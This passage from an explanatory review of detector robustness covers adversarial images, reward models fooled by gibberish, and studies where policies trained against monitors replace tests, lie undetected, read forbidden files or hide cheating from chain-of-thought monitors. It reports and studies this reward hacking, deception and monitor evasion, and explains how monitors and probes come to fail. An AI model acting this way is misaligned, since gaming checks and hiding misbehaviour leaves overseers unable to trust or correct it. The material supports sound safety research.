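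Researchers have since accepted the experimental result but disputed how much it explains. In the commentary *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them with the wrong labels learned little about ordinary photographs. So at least some adversarial examples come from quirks of a single network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the features in question lose most of their usefulness when networks learn from unlabelled images rather than learning to classify. These features may therefore be more like shortcuts that suit one kind of training than general facts about how cats look.

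### Reward models that prefer gibberish

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used two leading reward models, one of them ranked first on a public benchmark, to score random strings of tokens, answers by GPT-5, and gibberish found by reinforcement learning with the reward model's score as the only feedback. They ran two versions of this search against each model. The average scores were as follows.

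| Text | Top-ranked reward model | Other reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Searched gibberish, version A | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Searched gibberish, version B | +43.78 | +14.81 |

The top-ranked reward model scored all 800 of the version B texts, which were gibberish found by search, above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, but it scored none of the random strings above GPT-5's answer. This is a closer parallel to the altered digits than the Reddit summaries were, because any reader would see the error at once. It also differs from the classifiers' reaction to pure noise, because a reward model can give nonsense a low score, whereas a digit classifier has to divide its probability among ten digits.

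Zhang and colleagues cut the version A texts short at various points and scored the pieces. At every length up to 1,792 tokens, the pieces scored lower on average than GPT-5's answers. The average then jumped from about 7 to above 30 as the length reached 2,048. This doesn't fit the simplest linear account, in which many small contributions add up and the score should climb fairly steadily with length. The top-ranked model's error seems to depend on a long pattern as a whole.

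*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes overoptimization mainly to an excessive spread in the size of hidden states, the lists of numbers a network turns texts into before scoring them. Reward models commonly compute the score as a weighted sum of the hidden state, so an unusually large state can produce an extreme score. A linear classifier behaves similarly far from its training data, although the spread in hidden-state size arises from how reward models learn from comparisons. The paper also reports that penalizing abnormally large scores during training makes reward models more robust.

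Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition mathematics, using process reward models as the only source of reward. According to the paper's summary, the trained models got near-perfect scores from the reward models while getting under 4% of the mathematics right. That description combines two runs that failed in different ways.

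In the run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The solutions were elaborate and flawed. The researchers then had solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. In an earlier test on a larger Skywork model, rewording ordinary solutions had changed most scores by less than 0.1. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in size, but it suggests that a weakness can be nearly invisible in ordinary text and still account for much of the score gain from training.

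In the other run, a Qwen reward model with 7 billion parameters looked for the first wrong step. Within a hundred training steps, the score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had stopped doing mathematics and only said that it would solve the problem. Such an answer contains no wrong step, so the reward model was arguably correct about the question it had been trained to answer. This failure looks like overoptimization, but it doesn't involve much detector error.

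A direct search for tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution also had different effects on the two reward models. With 100 added tokens, the small Skywork model's average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954. The 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 0.287 to 0.352 at best, and the Qwen model's score fell. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model resisted the search because it scores a solution by its worst step, so raising one step's score can push another's below it. Each test used only eight solutions, but we would not expect such different results if all learned detectors shared a weakness to the same degree. The Qwen model's resistance to this search also did not protect it from a policy trained against it.

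### Monitors with random errors and with learned ones

If a search works by exploiting structured errors, a detector with unstructured errors should hold up better, even if it makes more of them. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in three environments where it learns to reward-hack without prompting or preparation, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

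- In the coding environment, the model can replace the tests that check its program.
- In the medical environment, the model earns full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer and half for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion.
- In the biography environment, the reward counts detail twice, and the model learns to invent facts. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims that were correct fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

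The most detailed results come from the coding environment, where every unmonitored run ended in hacking. The researchers tried two real monitors: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, and a judge, which is a much larger language model that rates the answer for signs of hacking. The penalty for a flagged answer was as large as the reward for a correct program, but most monitored runs still ended in hacking. With the judge, the trained model solved slightly more problems than before training, and with the probe it solved slightly fewer.

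They then simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, and the policy learned to program at least as well.

An example shows why random errors might do less harm. Suppose a policy can hack in ten equally common ways. One monitor always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth, while another catches each with a probability of 90%. Both monitors catch 90% of hacks before training. Under the first, the tenth way earns the full reward every time, so training makes it more common until the monitor catches almost no hacks. Under the second, every way of hacking has the same expected reward, so training can't find a better one.

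Hacking is worthwhile only if its average reward exceeds that of an honest attempt. A program receives 0.5 for being valid code and 3.0 for passing the tests, and it loses 3.0 if the monitor flags it. If the monitor flags a share p of hacks, the average reward for hacking is 3.5 − 3p. About 35% of honest attempts succeeded at the point when hacking usually began. If the monitor wrongly flags a share q of honest attempts, their average reward is therefore 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 3q, or 1.55 − 3q. For the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, this gives 0.8 for hacking and 1.25 for honest work, the figures that Wong and colleagues report. The same calculation works for the other monitors, using the detection rates that the researchers measured for the real ones before training.

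| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

On these figures, the probe never made hacking unprofitable, so its failure to prevent hacking can be explained without any special structure in its errors. The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy didn't make hacking unprofitable either, so a match between it and a real monitor would show little. A monitor with random errors needs more than 82.5% accuracy to make hacking unprofitable. With the judge, the two rewards were almost equal at the start, so even a small fall in its detection rate would favour hacking.

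Over training, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43% in the three runs the researchers examined most closely. A monitor with random errors can't lose accuracy on hacks this way, so the drop is better evidence of structured error than the comparison of final results. A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would do. The original judge started at 85.7% and another judge, GLM 5.1, at 85.2%, but policies trained with them solved 12.7% and 19.4% of test problems, respectively. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy. Letting a judge reason before its verdict helped the original judge but made GLM 5.1 worse.

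Wong and colleagues also showed the answers from those three runs to three judges that had played no part in training, and the judges' accuracy fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only three runs, and the 30% drop could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 48%. The researchers caution that the carry-over may be due to weak judges or to the instructions they gave the judges.

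### What happened inside the probe runs

A probe can fail either because the policy writes answers that the probe would have misjudged from the start, or because training changes the policy's activations so that the same text gets a lower score than before. Wong and colleagues separated these causes by running the probe on the same answers twice, once with activations from the trained model and once with activations from the original. They call the difference between the two scores "representation drift", which is negative when training lowered the probe's score.

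Drift averaged −0.24 on a probe whose scores run from 0 to 1. In the runs with a probe penalty, the policy first exploited errors the probe already had, and drift came later, once hacking was common. Drift was concentrated in the layer the probe read and one nearby. The policy received only a reward, with no direct signal from inside the probe, and earlier work had suggested that a reward alone would not cause drift.

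A probe trained on hacks from the same environment did better. The researchers built it from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place and found neither hacking nor drift. With seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems, the probe still suppressed hacking, but drift averaged −0.32. So drift can occur even when there is no misbehaviour to hide. In another such run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of answers early on, all of them honest. The drift that followed removed false alarms, making the probe more accurate on the answers the policy was giving.

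Training a policy changes the activations that a probe reads. This drift has no equivalent for classifiers, because altering a photograph doesn't change how the classifier processes photographs. The probe's errors are fixed as a function of the activations, but a policy can produce activations that trigger these errors without changing a word of its answer.

### Penalties and screening

The outcome also depended on how the developer used the monitor's verdict. A penalty reduces the reward for a flagged answer, while screening leaves the answer out of the update, so the policy learns nothing from it. Wong and colleagues compared these methods, varying the penalty's size and the monitor's sensitivity. They measured how much of the training signal came from the monitor by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps.

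A larger share went with less hacking (correlation −0.65), but also with somewhat more drift in the probe runs. Light penalties failed even without evasion, because the policy kept hacking and only occasionally lost reward. Under a heavy penalty, proportional to the probe's score and capped at twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the probe didn't flag. Screening didn't help with judges, but it eliminated drift in the probe runs, though the policy still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the beginning.

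Screening failed in four of ten runs even when it used the correct labels. The researchers counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. Screening removed every such answer but kept those that replaced the tests and also solved the problem. Those answers earned full reward, so the policy learned to replace the tests anyway. A monitor that makes no errors can therefore fail if its labels leave out some of the behaviour that leads to hacking.

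The mix of problems also affected how often and how early hacking appeared. With an easier set, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with all of them on the harder set, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. This fits the reward arithmetic, since honest work earns more reward on average when it succeeds more often. With the simulated monitor that is 90% accurate, honest work and hacking earn the same average reward if 20% of honest attempts succeed.

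The researchers then applied these lessons to the other environments, using more sensitive monitors, easier problems, stronger judges and screening with probes. In the medical environment, both kinds of monitor reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the flaw in the reward. In the biography environment, the improved judge suppressed hacking completely, but the best probe reduced it only slightly. That probe had caught 68% of hacks in the researchers' test collection, but only about 30% of those that emerged as the policy learned to hack.

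These results come from one small model, in environments with known flaws and reliable labels. The model wrote no chain of thought and the monitors read its answers and activations, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about monitors that read reasoning. Larger models may find subtler ways around a monitor, and better-built monitors may be harder to evade. No method in the study fully prevented hacking without reducing performance.

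### How much of the cause is shared

These experiments suggest that errors a search finds on some inputs tend to recur on others. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a change which fools a classifier on one image often works on different images. The 100 tokens that inflated the small Skywork model's scores also raised its average score on eight new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The gibberish search learned from one collection of prompts and succeeded on another, and the coding policy's hacks got past the judge on problem after problem. A policy in training needs errors that recur, because if a monitor's errors were fixed but unrelated from one problem to the next, what the policy learned on one problem would not help it on another.

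The errors may recur for different reasons in different detectors. The combined effect of many small changes explains a good deal about image classifiers, but it doesn't explain the sudden jump in the score for gibberish, and it may not describe a judge that reads written instructions. Another explanation seems to apply more widely: detectors learn cues that are useful on ordinary data but aren't what people care about. This fits the gains from wording in the mathematics experiment, and it would fit a judge that relies on how an honest answer usually looks. It is also less specific, because almost any error by a reasonably accurate detector could count as a useful cue that failed.

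Transfer doesn't settle the matter, because it means different things in the three cases. For images, it means that a change found with one network also fools another that was trained separately, and random noise of the same size provides a control. The mathematics experiment moved token strings between problems but kept the same reward model. Zhang and colleagues ran a new search for each reward model. They also note that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar text, and one method of adversarial training looks for answers on which reward models disagree. Shared errors are therefore less well established for reward models than for classifiers.

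A policy's answers fooled several judges, but the judges all used the same instructions, and the experiment had no equivalent of the random noise. The judges may have learned the same misleading cues, the instructions may have omitted something, or training may have selected hacks that any reader would find hard to recognize. In the last case, the judges would fail together without sharing a particular flaw. Human readers could help separate these explanations, since a person can still read the altered digits and would not be fooled by the gibberish.

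Researchers could test reward models more directly by adapting the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They could take pairs of summaries that labelers have compared, alter the rejected summary by search until a reward model scores it higher, and record it as the winner, then train a new reward model on these reversed pairs alone and test it on ordinary comparisons. If the new model predicted people's preferences better than chance, the errors found by search would come from cues that carry real information about quality, as many errors in image classifiers seem to. If it did no better than chance, the errors would be more like the quirks that Nakkiran found in single networks, and the case for a shared cause would be weaker.

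## Whether an outside attacker or the training process does the optimizing

Finding a detector's errors requires a search. With adversarial images, an attacker usually runs the search, but with reward models and monitors it is part of the developer's own training, even though the developer would prefer the detector to be right.

| | Attack on a classifier | Training against a reward model or monitor |
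|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong verdict | A better model, with wrong verdicts as a by-product |
| Knowledge of the detector | Gradients, scores or nothing | Usually scores, sometimes gradients |
| What can change | One input | The model's weights, and so all its later outputs |
| Persistence | The attacker has to present the input again | The change stays in the trained model |
| Who can stop it | The attacker | The developer |

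The people involved have different goals, but an attacker's optimizer and a training algorithm both simply follow whatever improves a score. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer the word "circumvention" to "obfuscation", which they think suggests an intent to conceal.

An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can compute gradients. An attacker without one may still be able to submit inputs and work from the scores, or try inputs that fooled a similar detector. Reinforcement learning usually works from scores too, but it spreads its attempts over many problems, while an attacker can make as many attempts on a single text. Each coding run by Wong and colleagues lasted 400 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, for a total of 102,400 scored answers. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026),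 in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested 256 candidate edits per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 candidates for one text. They warn that a detector can look misleadingly robust if the attack tries fewer candidates.

### What a developer can control

A developer can weaken the pressure of training by penalizing drift more heavily or stopping earlier. A developer can also redirect the pressure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the output that the prompt alone doesn't provide. A second term limits changes in which outputs follow a given chain of thought, so that training can't easily give the words private meanings. Finally, a developer can remove the pressure by leaving the monitor's verdict out of training, a sacrifice that OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*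 calls a "monitorability tax". The operator of a spam filter can't do any of this to a spammer, and can only improve the filter or make spam less profitable.

But developers can only end pressure that they know about. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how OpenAI accidentally let graders see the chains of thought of some recent models during training. Anthropic has had similar accidents. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reports no clear loss of monitorability but can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough of this pressure would reduce monitorability.

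### Cases that cross the line

Either an outside attacker or the training process can optimize against the same type of detector. Search engines use models that score passages for relevance, and outsiders plant passages designed to rank highly. Reward models score text in much the same way, but the optimizer is the policy being trained, which Tamber and colleagues call an "adaptive adversary". They used many of the same attacks on both kinds of model, and they argue that researchers have divided the subject into separate areas and so overlook shared weaknesses.

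In one case from image research, the optimizing is also done by training rather than by an outside attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay from FAR.AI, cites a 2017 result about classifiers trained to withstand small alterations. The usual attacks no longer worked on these classifiers, but alterations found on another network still did. Before this training, the usual attacks could detect weaknesses, but afterward their failure no longer showed that a classifier was robust. This is arguably the closest parallel to obfuscation in image research.

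### Ability and incentive

FAR.AI's essay offers a way to predict when training will exploit a detector. It distinguishes a main system, which will act in the world, from the helper systems that developers use to train or check it. The risk that the main system exploits a helper depends on the main system's ability and incentive to do so.

The main system's ability to fool the helper depends partly on its computing resources and on how much it knows about the helper, from a rough idea of the likely tests to full access to the helper's weights. Its incentive to do so is strongest when the helper's output is the training signal. It can also have an incentive when the output isn't used for training, if it understands its situation and has long-term goals that failing a check would set back.

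FAR.AI rated five approaches and called the ratings subjective.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, such as RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
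| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

RLHF and imitation learning have the same ability rating, so their difference in risk comes entirely from the incentive. Imitation learning rewards a model only for matching demonstrations, and the nearest thing to reward hacking is overfitting to them. In imitative iterated distillation and amplification, developers start with a model that imitates people, let it consult copies of itself on harder questions, and train a new model on the results. Such a system may be good at identifying its own weaknesses, but it has an incentive to avoid questions that would expose them.

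The incentive in this argument can belong to the optimization process rather than the main system. FAR.AI points out that when a helper provides the training signal, this process will tend to exploit the helper even if the main system isn't trying to, and that the process may be quite unintelligent.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran an experiment that separates incentive from opportunity. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply, and used 5% of it to train a small classifier to detect lies from a language model's activations. They then labelled the rest as though a truthful reply were worth 1, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. They trained policies on these labels, mainly using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

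If the classifier catches a share t of lies, an average lie is worth

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This exceeds the value of the truth only if t is below one third. At t = 0.7 the average lie is worth −0.1, so honesty should earn clearly more. But when the classifier caught less than about 70% of lies, policies trained by reinforcement learning lied in over 85% of their replies. They must have found lies that the classifier caught much less often than average, as one would expect if its errors are structured.

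With direct preference optimization, policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The labels rewarded undetected lies equally in both cases, but direct preference optimization learns from a fixed collection of replies, so the policy never gets to try its own lies and learn which ones score well. The ability to find high-scoring lies therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the model, and the developer chooses the algorithm.

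The strength of the KL penalty also affected the result. With a classifier that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies, and a stronger one brought the rate towards zero. With a classifier that caught about 90%, the penalty's strength mattered much less. The experiment used one dataset and models already trained for honesty, so these thresholds probably won't apply elsewhere.

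### Detectors used only for auditing

If the developer keeps the auditing tool out of the training signal, training doesn't directly reward a model for passing the audit. FAR.AI argues that there will still be some pressure to pass when developers act on the audit's verdicts, for example by aborting a run or changing its settings. Researchers overfit to a test set in much the same way if they keep checking it while they design a model, even though the model never trains on it.

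How much pressure leaks through depends on what happens after a failed audit. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a well-behaved model, and that the audit passes 90% of the well-behaved models and 10% of the others. If the developer discards every model that fails and starts an unrelated run, a model that passes is well-behaved with probability

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%

The number of failed runs makes no difference. But if the developer adjusts the training after each failure, and the adjustments raise the pass rate of badly behaved models to 60% without producing more well-behaved ones, the probability that a model that passes is well behaved falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If badly behaved models pass as often as well-behaved ones, the audit provides no information and the probability returns to 50%.

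*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference with a story about finding a French speaker. Someone who asks people to translate a phrase and picks the first who can is likely to find a French speaker. Bob instead puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a particular sentence in French, and the first passer-by gets ChatGPT to translate it. Selection also has limits, according to the essay. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

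In practice, developers will probably do something between discarding models and training on the verdict. FAR.AI expects that companies will be reluctant to abandon an expensive system over one failed check, and will instead adjust the training and try again. Its researchers had seen how much a little feedback can help an attacker. They had trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games but, without any adjustment, beat two other Go programs in only about 3%. A Go player on the team adapted the program's strategy after a few games of trial and error, and could then frequently beat one of the two.

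Researchers may also want a detector so that they can adjust training in response to it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that researchers who could detect misalignment could study how to prevent it by iterating against their detectors, or even training against them. Those adjustments may produce better models as well as bad ones that go undetected. The calculation above left out any such improvement, and researchers couldn't tell from the audit's pass rate alone which had happened.

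Training may also put some optimization pressure on an audit even if nobody acts on its results. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* observes that many proxies for alignment are already part of ordinary training objectives. For instance, if an audit checks whether answers sound honest, a reward model that favours honest-sounding prose will also push up the audit's score. The essay argues that developers should keep some proxies out of training, because what they leave out determines how well they can measure alignment later.

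### Reinforcement learning used as an attack

If the main difference between attacks and training is purpose, the same algorithm should give similar results in both roles. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* allows a partial test. It attacks reward models by training a policy with reinforcement learning, and compares that policy with one from ordinary training that had gone on too long. Both policies started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

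The attack used a different reward, however. Let M₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and M₂ the score from a second reward model. As long as M₁ was above the average for the starting model's answers to that prompt, the adversarial policy received

M₁ − λM₂

with λ between 8 and 12. If each score is the true quality G plus that model's own error, so that M₁ = G + ξ₁ and M₂ = G + ξ₂, this equals

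ξ₁ − λξ₂ − (λ − 1)G

At λ = 1, quality cancels out and the policy's reward depends only on the difference between the two errors. At λ = 10, each unit of quality lowers the policy's reward by nine units. An ordinary policy receives G + ξ₁, so better answers and errors in its favour both raise its reward.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the policy's answer to another answer but a stronger gold model preferred the other one. The attack succeeded on 99.31% of training prompts and ordinary training on 8.31%, even after running for three times as many steps as it took to produce the best policy. Many of the ordinary policy's answers were still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting. When the researchers attacked three leading reward models, human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the adversarial examples, compared with 18%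 to 24% of those from ordinary training.

Training an adversarial policy took about as long as ordinary policy training on the same number of GPUs, so computing power doesn't explain the gap. The researchers generated four adversarial answers per prompt and kept the one on which the reward models disagreed most, which helped the attack, but the choice of reward seems to matter more. Under a stricter definition of success, the attack succeeded 92.91% of the time with λ at its usual value and 16.41% with equal weights on the two models.

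So changing a search's purpose matters a lot when it changes what the search is rewarded for. Subtracting the second score puts the adversarial policy in much the same position as an image attacker, who can gain only from error. This subtraction isn't always necessary, since Zhang and colleagues found their gibberish using only one reward model's score.

Once an ordinary policy can no longer improve, any further increase in its score must also come from errors in the scoring. An ordinary training run can therefore gradually become something like an attack, even if the developer's purpose hasn't changed.

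### Obfuscation on tasks outside training

The changes that training makes to a model can also affect its behaviour on tasks that it never trained on.

Researchers tested whether obfuscation carries over in this way in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The models answered four kinds of multiple-choice question in which the prompt leaked a hint, such as a grader's scores or the user's opinion. The instructions told the model to ignore the hint, but the reward favoured the answer the hint pointed to. A language model acting as overseer penalized any mention of this reward hacking, either in the chain of thought or in the summary that followed it. The researchers trained each model on three of the four tasks and 800 ordinary questions, then tested it on the fourth task and on medical questions in which the user held a dangerous false belief.

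When the penalty applied to the chain of thought, the models used the hints almost whenever they could on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same pattern appeared on the held-out task and the medical questions. It also appeared when the penalty applied only to the summary and not to the content of the reasoning. One possible explanation, which Korbak and colleagues had proposed, is that some of the same weights produce both the reasoning and the final output.

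This is stronger evidence that obfuscation can carry over than that it usually does. The researchers trained with four random seeds, and their main graphs show the clearest examples from those runs. Even if obfuscation carried over in only a quarter of runs, a set of four would include at least one such run 68% of the time. The effect was weaker when the researchers removed the formatting that had marked the hints during training. With the larger model, it was clear on only two of the four held-out tasks. The models could also exploit the hints without reasoning, which may make obfuscation easier. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that results have been inconsistent on the wider question of whether reinforcement learning harms monitorability.

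Good behaviour can also carry over to a new task. Fel and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. The instructions forbade the model to read a file that contained the target. Under ordinary training, the model went from reading the file in 15% of attempts to reading it in 100% within ten updates. When training included a penalty based on the model's internal activations, the model almost stopped reading the file and solved 96–98% of problems honestly. The researchers then gave the trained models chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file. The ordinary model read it in 99% of attempts, and the models trained with a penalty read it in at most 0.4%.

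### Training that changes what the detector reads

Training can also change the detector's input without changing the text. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: honesty, obfuscated activations, where drift in the activations hides continuing misbehaviour, and obfuscated policies, which misbehave in ways the detector misjudges. The policies that learned to lie undetected in Cundy and Gleave's experiment seem to be obfuscated policies, because the researchers tested the replies using activations from the original model, which training had not changed.

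A short calculation shows where the pressure on activations comes from. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes the answer y, and s(y) the detector's score for that answer. The average score is the sum of π(y)s(y) over all answers. If a small training step changes the probabilities by Δπ(y) and the scores by Δs(y), the average changes by approximately

Σ s(y)Δπ(y) + Σ π(y)Δs(y)

The first sum comes from the policy writing different answers, and the second from the same answers getting different scores. The second sum is zero when the detector is a separate reward model, because training the policy can't change the score of a given answer. It usually isn't zero when the detector is a probe that reads the policy's own activations, because training can change those activations.

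Reinforcement learning normally uses only the first sum to update the weights. A developer can include the second by letting gradients pass through the probe. Fel and colleagues compared these choices in the Countdown experiment, testing the original probe on the same texts before and after training. When gradients passed through the probe, its accuracy fell from 98% to 57% after 150 updates (chance is 50%). In the other versions, its accuracy was still 87–90%. A new probe, fitted to the trained model's activations, reached 97–98% accuracy in every case.

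All of these versions had suppressed the forbidden behaviour, so the probe's failure wasn't obfuscation in the strict sense. The developer would still have lost a working detector, and might not notice if they took the lack of detections as a sign of success.

The same researchers found a similar contrast when they trained two other models to avoid harmful answers. They measured how often the original probe scored a harmful answer above a safe one, where guessing would give 0.5. Within 50 updates, this figure fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 when gradients passed through the probe. It stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 when the probe's score served only as a reward. After 400 updates with gradients passing through the probe, the figure for one model was 0.30, so the original probe usually scored harmful answers below safe ones. These comparisons used a single random seed.

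Keeping a probe's gradients out of training doesn't seem to guarantee that the probe keeps working. Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to shift activations, contrary to what Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded. The two studies used different models, tasks and probes, and it isn't clear which difference matters most.

Refitting the probe also has limits. In a very small network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the information a linear probe could use and let training continue after each removal. When they did this at least every ten steps, linear probes found almost nothing, but a more flexible probe still recovered the information almost perfectly. They didn't see clear signs of this in the experiments on harmful answers, where refitted linear probes kept working.

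A developer can remove the pressure on activations by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the policy's answers. Each answer's score then stays fixed, as it does with a separate reward model. Fel and colleagues found that this kept the original probe useful and reduced harmful answers further than training through the probe did, but it also led to more refusals of safe requests. With prolonged training, however, the answers became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which scored well as harmless but were of little use.

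## Whether the detector is wrong or the evidence is missing

Running a probe on a frozen copy of the model does not change what the policy writes. If a policy stops writing down that it is rigging a test, a monitor that reads its reasoning has less evidence to use, however good the monitor is.

A careful person can judge the altered panda and the Reddit summaries correctly from the same input the detector gets. A better classifier could therefore get any adversarial example right, but a better monitor may still miss an obfuscated hack if the evidence isn't in its input.

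An image classifier judges the picture it is given, but a reasoning monitor judges what the policy did by reading a trace, the chain of thought from a single run. The trace is only evidence about the policy's conduct, and training can remove that evidence.

### Two batches of a thousand traces

Suppose a developer has two batches of 1,000 traces, each with 200 from runs where the policy cheated and 800 from honest runs. In batch A, all 200 cheating traces mention the cheating, and the monitor misses 40 of them. In batch B, only 40 cheating traces mention it, and the other 160 look exactly like the 800 honest ones.

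The monitor's 40 misses in batch A are errors that a more careful reader could correct. In batch B, 960 traces look alike and 160 of them come from cheating runs, so each has a 1 in 6 chance of hiding a cheat. No reader can tell from the traces which ones those are. Flagging more of them catches more cheating, but produces on average five false alarms for every cheat caught.

| | Batch A | Batch B |
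|---|---|---|
| Cheating traces that mention the cheating | 200 | 40 |
| Most cheats a reader can catch without false alarms | 200 | 40 |
| False alarms needed, on average, to catch 160 cheats | 0 | 600 |
| Accuracy of always answering "honest" | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the best possible reader | 100% | 84% |

The best possible reader of batch B would correctly give each doubtful trace a 1 in 6 probability of cheating. A real monitor would probably be confident that those traces are honest, because clean traces usually came from honest runs before training. That overconfidence is a detector error. Correcting it would tell the developer that about a sixth of the clean-looking runs are cheating, though not which ones. But the correction requires runs from after training that the developer already knows to be honest or cheating, and these are hard to get.

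### What OpenAI's monitors caught

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the experiments that OpenAI announced in March 2025. The experiments began with a monitor that had no influence on the reward. The policy was OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model at the time, which was being trained on coding tasks. The monitor was GPT-4o, which was weaker at programming and had simple instructions to look for attempts to cheat the tests.

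During training, the policy learned two hacks that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, so they could calculate each monitor's recall, the share of hacks it flagged.

| Monitor | Ending early | Skipping tests | Both hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
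| GPT-4o, reading actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, reading reasoning and actions | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading reasoning and actions | 17% | 6% | 12% |

Both hacks were short, recognizable pieces of code that a text search could find, so the actions contained enough evidence to detect them. The monitor that read only actions still missed about 40% of the hacks. Adding the reasoning seems to have made the evidence easier to use. Detection also depends heavily on which model reads the evidence. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, did worse with the same material as the monitor with 95% recall, partly because it often gave no verdict at all.

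The paper prints two of the hacks that the better monitor missed, both of which belong with batch A. The monitor had identified the behaviour in each case. It accepted one because the policy had also written some correct code. In the other, it judged that the policy had skipped tests only for optional features. Baker and colleagues used the first instructions they tried, and expect that stricter instructions or a majority vote over several verdicts would help.

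### Putting the monitor in the reward

Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced model, this time letting the monitor read only the model's reasoning. The model could edit the tests, although the instructions prohibited this. They counted a run as cheating if the final code passed every test but failed at least one after they restored the original tests. They acknowledge that this measure misses other kinds of cheating.

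Without any penalty, cheating increased steadily, and the monitor's recall rose to nearly 100% about halfway through training. The monitor was unchanged, but the policy had become more explicit about its plans, so the traces contained more evidence.

The researchers then changed the reward so that a run had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. The new policy solved more tasks honestly than the unpenalized one throughout training. It cheated less, but still at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. Without their separate measure of cheating, the researchers would have seen a capable policy with almost no detected misbehaviour.

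A monitor can also screen answers when a policy is in use. In rejection sampling, the policy produces solutions to a problem until one passes the monitor or it reaches a limit, in this case 32 attempts. This resembles the best-of-n sampling described earlier, except that the score is only pass or fail. It takes more computing time, but it leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy cannot learn what the monitor misses.

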